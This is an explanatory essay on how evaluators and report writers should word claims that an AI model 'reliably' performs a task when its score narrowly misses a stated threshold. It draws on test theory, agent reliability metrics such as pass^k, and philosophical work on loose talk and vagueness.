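# How to word AI capability claims when a model nearly meets the threshold

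## From a test score to a sentence about ability

In AI evaluation, developers, government institutes and academic groups test language models by giving them sets of tasks and counting the successes. The results appear in model reports (also called model cards or system cards), which developers publish to describe a model's tests. A reader in a hurry skips the counts and reads the summary, where the result is given as a sentence, such as that the model can translate contracts, reliably does so, or cannot. Such a sentence is a capability claim, and someone had to decide that the score supported it.

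Wording the claim is easy when a model succeeds on 99 tasks out of 100, or on none, but harder when it nearly meets the threshold, the success rate at which evaluators accept the claim. Suppose a developer's evaluators ask a model to repair 100 pieces of faulty software, and the methods section of their report defines "reliably" as success on at least 80% of the tasks. The model repairs 76, which is a near miss, a result that falls short of the threshold by a small margin. Whoever writes the summary must decide whether to say that the model reliably repairs software faults, that it nearly does, or that it cannot. Saying that it cannot repair them looks absurd after 76 successful repairs, though saying that it cannot reliably repair them does not.

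Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) told policymakers near the front of *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents, which work through multi-step tasks on their own, "can now reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" refers to a success rate of about 80%, which the report gives much later. The report adds that this rate is probably below what many professional settings would require before letting a system work unsupervised.

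### The steps in between

Getting from a test score to a sentence about ability takes several decisions, most of them made before anyone looks at a threshold. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain these decisions in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* using an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, we have to pick some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. They call this operationalisation, which means turning an ability into particular tasks, each with a success condition. If we test Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases, we learn about his ability with Ming vases only as far as the two kinds resemble each other.

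For the software example, the evaluators must choose which faults to include and what counts as a repair. They might require only that the repaired program run correctly, or also that an engineer be willing to use it. Working code may not meet the stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's code worked but still needed a good deal of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality. Success conditions can also be too fussy. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to have got worse between two updates, when only the way it formatted its code had changed. If four of the model's 24 failures in the running example were of that sort, counting them as successes would raise its score from 76 to 80.

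Kevin's score also depends on background conditions, such as the light in his room, how long he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up. For a language model, these conditions are the wording of the prompt, the settings that govern how the model picks each next word, and any tools or extra software around it. Evaluators vary them to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Harding and Sharadin count all of these conditions as part of the test rather than the model, so the same model can earn several scores. A summary with "the model" as its subject leaves the conditions out, so the reader can't tell whether 76 came from one hasty prompt or a month of refinement.

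Calculating the score also involves a choice. Dividing the number of successes by the number of tasks is very common, but it treats every task as equally informative. A hundred tasks is also a small sample, and the confidence interval around 76%, meaning the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with it, includes 80%. The only mechanical step is comparing the score with the threshold, since 76 is less than 80. The writer then chooses how to word the result, which the arithmetic doesn't determine.

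### What the score is evidence of

Kevin may be able to identify Ming vases and still get several wrong because he is tired or the lamp is dim. Harding and Sharadin borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, the ability he has, and performance, what he does on a given occasion. Poor performance doesn't prove a lack of competence. The gap between them can be wide in language models, since adding a few worked examples to the prompt, or telling the model to reason step by step, often raises its score without changing the model itself.

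A score can also overstate ability. Kevin might score highly because he has already seen these vases with their labels. Harding and Sharadin report that GPT-4 had largely memorised one of the standard datasets for testing causal reasoning. They also report that BERT, an earlier language model, did well on tests of logical inference partly by treating a conclusion as valid whenever it shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. So a score of 76 may understate or overstate what the model can do, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

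Evaluators nonetheless tend to present scores as if they were reading a height off a ruler. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this is a mistake. A score is evidence from which someone infers a capability, and the inference already depends on a theory of what being capable means. Most evaluators, they think, rely without saying so on classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

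φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is a random error that averages to zero. On this theory, a model's capability is its average success across the tasks, and 76 out of 100 is a slightly noisy measurement of it.

Item response theory, the basis of many adaptive exams, starts from a hidden ability instead. In its simplest form it makes the chance of success on task *i*

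P(success) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where θ is now the ability, bᵢ reflects how hard the task is, aᵢ how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two models could each repair 76 programs and come out with different abilities, because their failures fell on tasks with different values of aᵢ.

Jo and Wilson tried both theories, and two more that split capability into separate skills, on seven open-source models and eight kinds of task. The first two theories generally ranked the models the same way, but the levels could differ. One model had equal accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because the questions there were easier. This difference matters for a threshold claim, which is about level, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which model is better.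 "At least 80% of tasks" is a threshold on average success and has no ready equivalent on the scale of estimated ability.

The classical theory has a second weakness when the test-taker is a model. A person's slips are more or less random, so they cancel out over a long test. A model's score can shift systematically with the phrasing of the questions, the settings or the preceding text, and the shift doesn't cancel out because test designers usually write each question in only one way. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to fill in an "Evaluation Card" that records what a higher score should mean and which sources of variation they held fixed. Some object that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are quick engineering tools that need no such theory. Jo and Wilson accept the quick use, but answer that the assumptions need stating once people carry a score beyond its original setting. A sentence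 about the score in a summary for the general reader carries it beyond that setting.

Others have reached similar conclusions by considering what psychologists call validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists two standing risks, that a test can leave out part of the ability and that its scores can depend on something irrelevant to it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) also insists on distinguishing benchmark results from the capabilities behind them, because leaked test questions and errors in the answer key can distort the results.

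### Four questions about one sentence

Even if the evaluators have dealt with all this and trust their score of 76, people can disagree about the claim "the model reliably repairs software faults", often because they are answering different questions.

The sentence is false by the evaluators' own definition. Whether it is acceptable to say is a separate question, because people often say false things without anyone objecting. *Pragmatic Halos*, a linguistics paper (Lasersohn, 1999), retells a story about Marie, who lives one block outside the Paris city limits. At a party in London, she says that she lives in Paris. This is literally false but harms no one. At a meeting about a Paris local election, the same words could leave her listeners with a false belief that matters.

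Whether a sentence misleads therefore depends on what hearers come to believe, so even a true sentence can mislead. In *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, Carter imagines people wondering whether there is enough food in the house for dinner. The fridge holds three eggs, a bottle of beer and half a pot of yoghurt. It is fine to say "The fridge is empty", even though that is false. Saying "The fridge isn't empty" would be true but wrong in this context, because it conveys that the fridge is not even close to empty. A cautious-looking sentence in a model report carries the same risk. "The model does not reliably repair software faults" is true at a score of 76 under the definition, but a manager who reads it may conclude that the model fails most of the time.

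The result alone does not determine what anyone should do about it. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not need to assert that the models had this ability before acting. A sound capability claim also leaves open what to do with a model at work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) illustrates this with legal work, where a model's average benchmark score, the chance of a defect after a lawyer has checked its output, and the rate at which defects reach clients are three different quantities. A firm might be content with 76% if its engineers check every repair, but turn down 95% if repairs go live unchecked.

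### Stated thresholds, vague words and loose talk

The evaluators in the running example helped their readers by stating a threshold. Often a word only implies one. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "reliably" in its opening summary without giving a figure. Its body reports that agents succeed on half of the software tasks that last just over two hours and on 80% of much simpler 25-minute tasks, then concludes that reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible. A reader might guess from this that the threshold for "reliably" is somewhere above 50% and no higher than 80%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the rate in the same sentence as the claim, saying that models can complete hour-long software tasks "with >40% success". Readers who think 40% is rather low for "can" are able to see the figure they disagree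 with.

Even an unqualified "can" implies some minimum success rate above zero. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It would eventually produce a correct answer to any question, but hardly anyone would say it can do the tasks it gets right by chance.

An implied threshold is usually vague, in the way that "tall" is vague. No exact height makes a man tall, so people hesitate or disagree about someone who is 180 cm, and measuring him again won't help. "Three o'clock", however, names an exact instant. If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after it, then "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is, on Lasersohn's account, false but close enough to the truth for most purposes, which he calls loose talk. He separates loose talk from vagueness by checking whether a speaker can admit the discrepancy without contradiction. "Although John is bald, he has some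 hair" makes sense, because "bald" has no exact boundary. "Although Mary arrived at three o'clock, she didn't arrive until slightly after three o'clock" is a contradiction, which suggests that "three o'clock" keeps its exact meaning even when people use it loosely.

Added words can make a vague term precise or a precise term vague. *Vagueness and linguistics* points out that a measurement makes "tall" precise ("3 feet tall"), while a hedge makes "2 o'clock" vague ("approximately 2 o'clock"). The evaluators' definition makes "reliably" precise in the same way as the measurement. Under that definition, 76% is a clear miss, though it may still be small enough to overlook. If "reliably" were left undefined, 76% might be a borderline case that no further testing could resolve. A summary writer who uses "nearly" makes the claim vague again. Her sentence is easier to defend, but no one can say how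 close a score must be to count as "nearly". "Reliably" is also still vague to anyone who reads only the summary, because the definition isn't in it.

Unlike Lasersohn, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who devised the story about Marie, treat "bald" as loose talk too. On their view, only a man with no hair is strictly bald, and we stretch the word to cover others. Lasersohn doubts that this works for every vague word, since no number of grains sets a strict standard for "heap" the way zero hairs does for "bald". "Reliably" does have such a standard, at 100%, so on Sperber and Wilson's approach one could argue that the word is always a little loose when applied to a model that sometimes fails, unless a definition is stated.

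There are four views on what to write when the model scores 76, four points below the threshold. On the strict view, the model missed the threshold, so the sentence is false and does not belong in the summary. On the loose-talk view, the sentence is also false, but a writer may use it when four points make no difference to what her readers want to know. On the contextual view, the threshold changes with the use, so "reliably" may be true of the model when it repairs a hobbyist's scripts and false when it repairs hospital software. On the precautionary view, the writer should consider which mistake would do more harm and choose the wording that guards against it, even if no one has shown that the model has the capability.

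## The strict view, on which a missed threshold makes the claim false

On the strict view, the evaluators fixed the meaning of "reliably" in their report when they set an 80% threshold before running the test. The threshold is a stipulated definition, one that an author sets for her own text instead of taking it from ordinary usage. Unlike a dictionary definition, it can't be wrong about how people use the word, though it can be unhelpful. Wherever it applies, it determines which sentences are true. At a score of 76, "the model reliably repairs software faults" is therefore false in this report, just as "the model repaired 80 programs" would be.

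A stipulated standard can be precise without being demanding. The philosophers Bolinger and Sandgren, in *Strictly Speaking*, imagine someone who stipulates that two events are simultaneous if at most five seconds separate them. A physicist would think this very loose, but under it events four seconds apart are simultaneous and events six seconds apart aren't. It would be odd to argue that six seconds is close enough to five, because the five seconds were already the allowance for being close enough. Similarly, the 80% threshold already allows a model to fail on 20 of the 100 programs, so calling a model that repairs 76 reliable would mean allowing four more failures.

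Keeping to the definition also helps readers. Someone comparing two reports that share it can infer, without seeing the scores, that every model described as reliable scored at least 80. Once writers start making exceptions, she has to look up each score.

### One concession at a time

Defenders of the strict view can also worry that one exception will lead to more. Suppose the evaluators let 76 pass because four points is a small shortfall. Their next model scores 72, which is only four points below a score they already accepted. It is hard to explain why four points matter now if they didn't last time, so 72 passes too, and then 68. After twenty such exceptions the threshold is zero, and a model that repairs nothing counts as reliable. The argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so even a single grain should count as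 a heap.

The argument is logically weaker than it looks. The paradox is hard to escape for a vague word such as "heap", but the evaluators defined "reliably" precisely, so the sentence is true at 80 and false at 79. They could also be lenient without starting a slide, by accepting any score within four points of 80 and always measuring from 80, so that 76 passes and 75 fails. The slide happens only if they measure each new concession from the last score they accepted.

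However, accepting any score within four points of 80 is the same as setting the threshold at 76. If the evaluators announce this before the test, it is compatible with the strict view, though they should have written 76 in the definition. If they decide on it after seeing the score, they are using the result to set the standard it should be judged by. Such leniency would probably also apply only to scores below the threshold, since it's hard to imagine a developer declining to call a model reliable because it scored 84, only slightly above 80.

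The argument's remaining claim is that if a developer described its last model as reliable at 76, it will find it awkward to tell customers that the new one, at 74, is not. This prediction about people seems plausible, but the argument includes no evidence that evaluators behave this way.

### What engineers mean by reliability

The evaluators could have used an existing definition instead of inventing one. ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, "without failure", for a given time interval and under given conditions. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has the same wording in its entry *reliability* (2015). According to its notes, the interval can be in any unit that suits the item, such as operating cycles or distance run, and the conditions include stress levels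 and maintenance. For a model that repairs software, the natural unit would be the number of repairs.

Engineers also treat reliability as a matter of degree, although "without failure" sounds like a demand for perfection, and a model that failed on 24 programs is far from perfect. Electropedia's entry for reliability as a measure defines it as the probability of performing as required throughout the interval. An item can therefore have a reliability of 0.9 over a thousand cycles and a lower one over ten thousand. Neither entry specifies how high the probability must be for an item to count as reliable, so each industry sets its own target, and some targets are extremely demanding. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that aviation certifiers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

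The engineering definition therefore only partly supports the strict view. It gives no reason to set the threshold at 80%, but it shows that a success rate means little unless we know how long the model has to keep succeeding.

The definition is also hard to apply to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run under. But an agent may reach the right result unsafely, and users may ask it for things its designers didn't specify. The evaluators in the running example have settled these questions for their 100 programs, but a customer's programs may be quite different.

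### More accurate, but only slightly more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They gave agents 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agents attempted every task five times. An early version of the study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and the ICML conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

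The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still performs well when someone rewords the instructions or a tool stops working. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. They averaged the first three into an overall score but left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

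Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. The study is limited because it used only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and another team might weight the dimensions differently. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a higher score brings greater reliability.

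We need to be careful about what "consistency" means here. For the outcome of each task, the researchers calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. (Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated this calculation.) Five successes out of five give a consistency of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. So a high score on this measure would not justify saying that a model reliably repairs software faults, which requires it to succeed as well.

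Princeton researchers drew on the same study in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmark testing from NIST, the US standards institute. They state that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task "does not reliably succeed on that task", since it may fail on any given attempt. That rate is close to 76%, and the statement looks like direct support for the strict view.

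However, their 70% refers to repeated attempts at one task, whereas the score of 76 comes from one attempt at each of 100 tasks. Two very different models could get that score. One might repair the same 76 programs every time and never the other 24. It reliably repairs those 76, and engineers could learn which faults not to give it. The other might have a 76% chance of repairing each program. By the Princeton researchers' standard, it would reliably repair none of them, or at least would repair none much more dependably than their 70% agent.

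The researchers also advise against presenting results from a single run as proof of reliable capability. If they are right, one attempt per program could not support the summary sentence even at a score of 84. But they don't say what success rate would be high enough, so their comment is better evidence that the evaluators chose a weak definition than that missing it by four points is too much.

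### Five repairs in a row

How much the four points matter depends partly on how often the model has to succeed. Suppose an engineer needs five repairs in a row, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that all five succeed is the success rate multiplied by itself five times:

0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25

0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

A four-point gap on a single repair grows to about seven points when all five must succeed. This supports the strict view a little, because a shortfall that looks trivial in a table may matter in use. But even the model that met the threshold fails to complete all five repairs two times out of three. To have an 80% chance of completing them all, a model would need a success rate of nearly 96% on each. These figures support raising the threshold more than they support enforcing it at 80%.

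Evaluators can measure repeated success directly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across the tasks. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k attempts from n. With four successes in five attempts, for example, there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and both succeed in six of them, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.6. An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. For a model with a 76% chance on every program, five attempts give a pass^5 of about 25% and a pass@5 of about 99.9%. Someone who can check the answers and keep the best one will care about the second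 figure, but a customer who gets only one conversation with an agent will not.

Yao and colleagues tested customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer and then checking whether the agent had left the shop's database in the correct state. GPT-4o, the best performer at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but had a pass^8 below 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The real figure was much higher because the agent could solve some tasks nearly every time.

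Evaluators therefore can't calculate pass^k from an average score. The model that always repairs the same 76 programs has a pass^5 of 76%, about three times that of the model with a 76% chance of repairing each program. With only one attempt per program, evaluators can't tell which of the two models they have.

Results from October 2026 still show a gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work with several stages, counts an attempt as a success only if every decision in it is correct. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 at least once in three attempts (a pass@3 of 0.542) but only 15 all three times (a pass^3 of 0.312). On a different group, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, because it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. The worst results were on a group where 11 of 13 agents had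 a pass^3 of zero.

Some researchers now reserve the word "reliability" for repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the average success rate as a measure of capability and the share of tasks solved on every run as a measure of reliability. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance, describes pass^k as the criterion that fits industrial standards, although its default figure is the success rate on a single attempt. Adopting pass^k would make "reliably" more demanding but wouldn't eliminate near misses. Evaluators would still have to choose k and a threshold, and a model with a pass^5 of 76% would narrowly miss a threshold of 80%.

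### Does anything favour the strict reading?

The case for the strict view has so far relied on the evaluators having defined "reliably". Without a definition, we would need some other reason to prefer a demanding reading of the word over a relaxed one, and Bolinger and Sandgren argue that strictness alone is never such a reason. They are responding to an argument philosophers sometimes make, that because a word's strictest meaning is so demanding, most of what people say with it is false. Applied here, the argument would be that only a model that never fails is strictly reliable, no such model exists, and so every claim of reliability is false.

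Bolinger and Sandgren reply with an example about a hiker who warns her companions not to drink from a stagnant pool. Peter objects that the wind is stirring the water, so it isn't quite stagnant. The hiker can agree that he is right, strictly speaking, and still stand by what she said, because she wanted to know whether the water was safe, and water becomes unsafe well before it is perfectly still. They hold that what she said is true, whereas Lasersohn, who explains such remarks with "pragmatic halos", counts them as false but close enough.

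Bolinger and Sandgren contrast the hiker with a patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, he takes the claim back, because he meant by the word whatever doctors mean by it. They call this deference and give two signs of it: speaking strictly wouldn't interfere with the speaker's purpose, and once corrected, he withdraws the claim and changes how he uses the word. The strict reading is right for the patient because he defers to it, but wrong for the hiker, who doesn't. Some strict standards seem hard to abandon, which Bolinger and Sandgren attribute to their usefulness.

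This defeats the version of the strict view on which any failure makes "reliably" false. It is a much weaker objection to the version that rests on a stipulated definition, because the definition provides the presumption that ordinary language lacks. The writer of the report is in the patient's position. If an engineer showed her that the methods section sets the threshold at 80% and the results report 76%, we would expect her to correct the sentence. It would be strange for her to answer, as the hiker might, that he was right but it didn't matter. Her readers want to compare models, and a fixed standard helps them do it. By Bolinger and Sandgren's own test, then, the strict reading is correct in the body of the report.

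The summary is a harder case. Bolinger and Sandgren also describe Gus, a botanist who tells his neighbours at a picnic that his brownies contain nuts. He knows that the peanuts in them are legumes, but he is using "nuts" as his neighbours do. A summary writer might similarly claim to be using "reliably" in its everyday sense, for readers who will never read the methods section.

The trouble with this defence is that Gus and his neighbours agree on what counts as a nut, but people don't similarly agree that 76% counts as reliable. Many readers may expect more than 80%, and Bengio and colleagues thought even 80% too low for many professional uses. Any reader who finds the definition will also assume that it covers the summary, since both are in the same report. A writer who wants the everyday sense would do better to use a word her colleagues haven't defined.

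## The loose-talk view, on which a near miss is close enough to say

The loose-talk view lets a writer say some things that are strictly false, so it needs an account of when a falsehood is close enough to the truth. Linguists and philosophers have proposed several accounts, and they don't all treat a near miss the same way.

The accounts are easier to compare on a sentence that states the threshold, such as "the model meets the 80% bar" in the summary. That sentence is strictly false at scores of 79.6% (796 repairs in a longer test of 1,000 programs), 76% and 62%.

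### How a pragmatic halo works

Lasersohn starts from an expression's strict meaning, such as the instant that "three o'clock" names. The context supplies other instants that differ from it only in ways nobody present cares about, such as fifteen seconds or two minutes past three. The strict meaning and these alternatives make up the expression's pragmatic halo, which is ordered by closeness to the strict meaning. The alternatives must be the same kind of thing as the strict meaning, so the halo of a time contains only times.

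Longer expressions get their halos from the halos of their parts. When an expression β applies to another expression γ, we apply every member of β's halo to every member of γ's:

H(βγ) = {f(x) : f ∈ H(β), x ∈ H(γ)}

Combining two halos with three members each gives up to nine results. In the simplest case, only one expression has alternatives. Suppose the halo of "three o'clock" contains 3:00, 3:00:15, and 3:02. The halo of "Mary arrived at three o'clock" then contains three claims, one for each time. Lasersohn counts the sentence as close enough to true if at least one of these claims is true. If Mary arrived at 3:02, the sentence is false but the third claim is true, so the sentence is close enough.

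Adding "exactly" removes the outermost members of the halo without changing the strict meaning. If only 3:00 and fifteen seconds past remain, the halo no longer includes the time Mary arrived, so "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" isn't close enough to true. A little slack usually remains, since few people who say "exactly" care about milliseconds.

Slack regulators are words that adjust how much approximation is permitted. Like "exactly", "all" and "perfectly" permit less. "Roughly" permits more, but it works differently, by changing the strict meaning to include nearby alternatives. "Mary arrived at roughly three o'clock" is therefore strictly true if she arrived at 3:02.

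Likewise, "80%" strictly means 80, and its halo contains nearby numbers. Because a bar sets a minimum, the halo of "the model meets the 80% bar" contains claims with nearby minimums, such as "the score is at least 79.5". If readers care only about whole percentage points, the halo reaches down to 79.5, and a score of 79.6 is close enough. A score of 76 is close enough only for readers to whom four points make no difference. At 62, the model fails on 38 programs in every 100 instead of the permitted 20, and it's hard to imagine anyone who cares about an 80% bar but not about those extra failures.

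Adding "exactly" is a poor way to remove the slack here, because with quantities it also rules out higher numbers. Lasersohn notes that "John has seven chairs" seems true if he has eight, but "John has exactly seven chairs" doesn't. Similarly, "the model repairs exactly 80% of the programs" would be false of a model that repairs 84%. A writer who wants to exclude 79.6% but not 84% needs something like "at least 80.0%".

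### Which differences we can ignore

Whether we can ignore a discrepancy depends on our purposes, not just on its size. Lasersohn imagines raiders waiting for a town to fall asleep before they attack. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough if a few insomniacs are awake at home, but not if the people awake are lookouts, even if there are fewer of them.

A model's failures, like the lookouts, can be few and still matter. The 24 programs it failed to repair might have obscure faults that few customers will ever meet, or they might include every program with a fault that lets an attacker in. The shortfall is four points either way, so a writer who defends her summary only by saying that four points is a small number hasn't shown that the failures are unimportant.

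Small allowances can also add up. Suppose in some context anything within fifteen minutes of three counts as three, and being on your own block counts as being home. Mary reaches her block at 3:14 and goes indoors much later. Lasersohn's rules imply that "Mary arrived home at three" is close enough, and he is inclined to accept this, though he isn't sure. This is harder to accept in a model report. If a model repairs 72 of 100 programs and nearly repairs four more, a lenient evaluator could count 76 repairs, and a lenient writer could then treat 76 as 80 and report that the model met the bar of 80.

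Lasersohn explains why we speak this way using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that we expect speakers to tell the truth, but also not to give more information than we need. Saying how many seconds after three Mary arrived would be too much. Even "Mary arrived between 2:59 and 3:01" sounds pedantic, although it claims less than "Mary arrived at three". This explanation suits clock times better than test scores, because "the model scored 76%" is true and no longer than "the model meets the 80% bar".

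### What a loose speaker takes on

In *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, Lauer asks when a sensible speaker will choose to speak loosely, as distinct from when the language allows it. One of his examples is a speaker who knows that 489 people attended a rally and says there were five hundred. Another is "Mary was here by three", said of someone who arrived at 3:02. The second example supports the loose-talk view because "by three" sets a limit, as a threshold does, and people still use it loosely.

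Yet Lauer also thinks that anyone who asserts a sentence commits herself to acting as though she believes its strict meaning, even when everybody understands her loosely. In his example, someone making coffee for a council meeting asks how many people are coming. "Thirty", says a colleague who expects 27. That answer is fine for making coffee. But if the person making coffee then says that they will have a quorum, the colleague has to take her answer back and say "actually, only 27". She can't carry on as if she had said "about thirty", even though that is what she meant and what everyone understood.

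A speaker therefore has to consider whether the loose sentence will do for now and whether the strict truth is likely to matter later. In conversation, a quick correction usually fixes a wrong guess. The writer of a model report can't rely on that, because she won't be there when readers draw their conclusions. Some readers only want a general impression, but others need the claim to be strictly true, such as a buyer whose contract requires an 80% success rate. On Lauer's account, it is risky to publish "the model meets the 80% bar" when the model scores 76%. It is somewhat risky even at 79.6%, since that score still doesn't satisfy the contract.

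The speaker must also gain something by speaking loosely. Lauer points out that on Lasersohn's account alone, someone from Frankfurt could say that she is from Berlin whenever her listener only wants to know her country. People don't do this, because "Frankfurt" and "Germany" are just as easy to say. The same reasoning rules out saying that a model that scores 62 meets a bar of 80. Some readers may only want to know whether the model succeeds more often than it fails, which makes 62 and 80 equally good for them, but "the model succeeds more than half the time" would tell them that without being false. At 76, too, the writer gains little by mentioning the bar when she could give the score.

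A writer might gain something by saying loosely that a model "meets" the threshold if the score were long-winded or hard to explain, but even then she could write "nearly meets". Lauer argues that no English word merely lets a sentence be further from the truth and still acceptable, without changing its strict meaning. A writer who thinks the gap is worth signalling has no reason to say something false, so she will choose a hedge that makes her sentence true.

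### What the readers were asking

In *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Hoek explains loose readings using the question under discussion, which is what the people in a conversation are trying to find out. If the literal claim is more detailed than the question requires, listeners replace it with one that answers the question.

Dinges (2023), in *Absolute gradable adjectives and loose talk*, shows how to derive the loose reading of "Hannah is 6 foot 2". The speaker pretends, for simplicity, that everyone's height is a whole number of inches, and the question is how tall Hannah is to the nearest inch. The loose reading must agree with the literal claim wherever the pretence holds, and it must not depend on any distinction finer than the question requires. The only claim that meets both conditions is that Hannah is within half an inch of 6 foot 2.

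The same steps work for "the model meets the 80% bar". If readers want the score to the nearest ten points, we pretend that scores come only in multiples of ten, and the sentence conveys that the score is at least 75. If they want it to the nearest point, the sentence conveys that the score is at least 79.5. If they want to know whether the model reached 80, the sentence conveys only its literal meaning, that the score is at least 80.

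| What readers want to know | What the sentence conveys | 79.6% | 76% | 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score to the nearest ten points | At least 75% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| The score to the nearest point | At least 79.5% | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Whether the score reached 80% | At least 80% | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

Whether 76 is close enough to 80 depends on what the readers are asking, so a writer who doesn't know their question can't tell which row applies to her case.

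Hoek also disagrees with Lasersohn in thinking that a loose reading sometimes requires more than the literal one. On Lasersohn's account it can't, because a halo always includes the strict meaning and only adds alternatives to it. Dinges gives the example of "the stick is bent". On one widely held theory, this is literally true of a stick with the slightest curve, but people use it to say that the curve is substantial. Dinges has to revise Hoek's theory to cover such adjectives, but he keeps its main idea.

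Loose readings can count against a developer. If a model scores 81, "the model exceeds the 80% bar" is literally true. But if readers want the score only to the nearest ten, the lowest rounded score above 80 is 90, so the sentence conveys that the model scored at least 85. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers really interpret it that way. Still, a writer who relies on a loose reading to say that a model scoring 76 meets the bar can't then insist on the literal reading for a model scoring 81.

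### Why the order of sentences matters

Carter noticed that whether loose talk sounds acceptable can depend on the order of the clauses. "Lena arrived at 9 o'clock, but she did not arrive at 9 o'clock exactly" sounds fine. "Lena did not arrive at 9 o'clock exactly, but she arrived at 9 o'clock" sounds odd, although it has the same parts and the same strict meaning. In Lasersohn's system, "exactly" affects only the phrase it is attached to, so the order shouldn't matter. Lauer's theory has trouble with the acceptable version, because the first clause commits the speaker to nine o'clock sharp, and she shouldn't then be able to add that Lena didn't arrive at that time.

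On Carter's explanation, a sentence can change which differences matter in later sentences. Once someone has said "exactly", small differences matter from then on. An unrounded number has the same effect. After hearing that Pyotr drove 796 miles, we no longer accept that he drove 800.

If Carter is right, a loose claim is easier to defend in a report's summary than in its conclusion. A reader who sees "the model repairs 80% of faults" in the summary and later finds the figure of 76% may take it as a refinement. The same sentence in the conclusion, after the table of results, looks like a mistake. This defense of the summary is limited, because people often read the results first or return to the summary for something to quote.

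The choice of number also matters. According to Carter, "9 o'clock" can cover half an hour either side, but "9.02" covers only about half a minute. Readers may take an 80% threshold loosely because 80 is round, but they would probably take a 78.5% threshold literally.

Carter's theory also helps defend the loose-talk view against the worry that one concession leads to another. In his model, differences that we can ignore one at a time may add up to one that we can't ignore. Someone who treats 76 as 80, and on another occasion treats 72 as 76, doesn't have to treat 72 as 80.

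### Could the sentence be true after all?

Armstrong, in *Truth and imprecision*, thinks the views discussed so far set the standard for truth too high by treating the loose sentence as false. If "six o'clock" means a single instant, no bell has ever rung at six o'clock, because ringing takes time. Armstrong prefers the principle that we should interpret people's words so that what they say is, on the whole, true.

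He proposes that a sentence can literally express several claims at once, one for each interpretation that the people in the conversation are prepared to accept. The sentence is literally true if at least one of those claims is true. If they accept any of three short intervals as "six o'clock", then "the bell rang at six o'clock" is true as long as the bell rang during one of them.

This resembles a halo, except that Armstrong calls true what Lasersohn calls false but close enough. The difference could matter to a developer accused of publishing a false statement, but it doesn't obviously help when the score is 76. The evaluators define meeting the bar in their methods section as repairing at least 80 programs in 100, which seems to leave only one acceptable interpretation. Although people who have read only the summary haven't agreed to that definition, they also haven't agreed to count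 76 as 80.

Armstrong also discusses evidence that seems to count against his proposal. If someone says that 8,000 people attended a rally and a friend objects that the number was slightly lower, the speaker will often reply, "OK, fine, you're right". Armstrong accepts that any theory has to explain such concessions. The simplest explanation is that the original statement was false. We would expect the writer of a report to concede in the same way.

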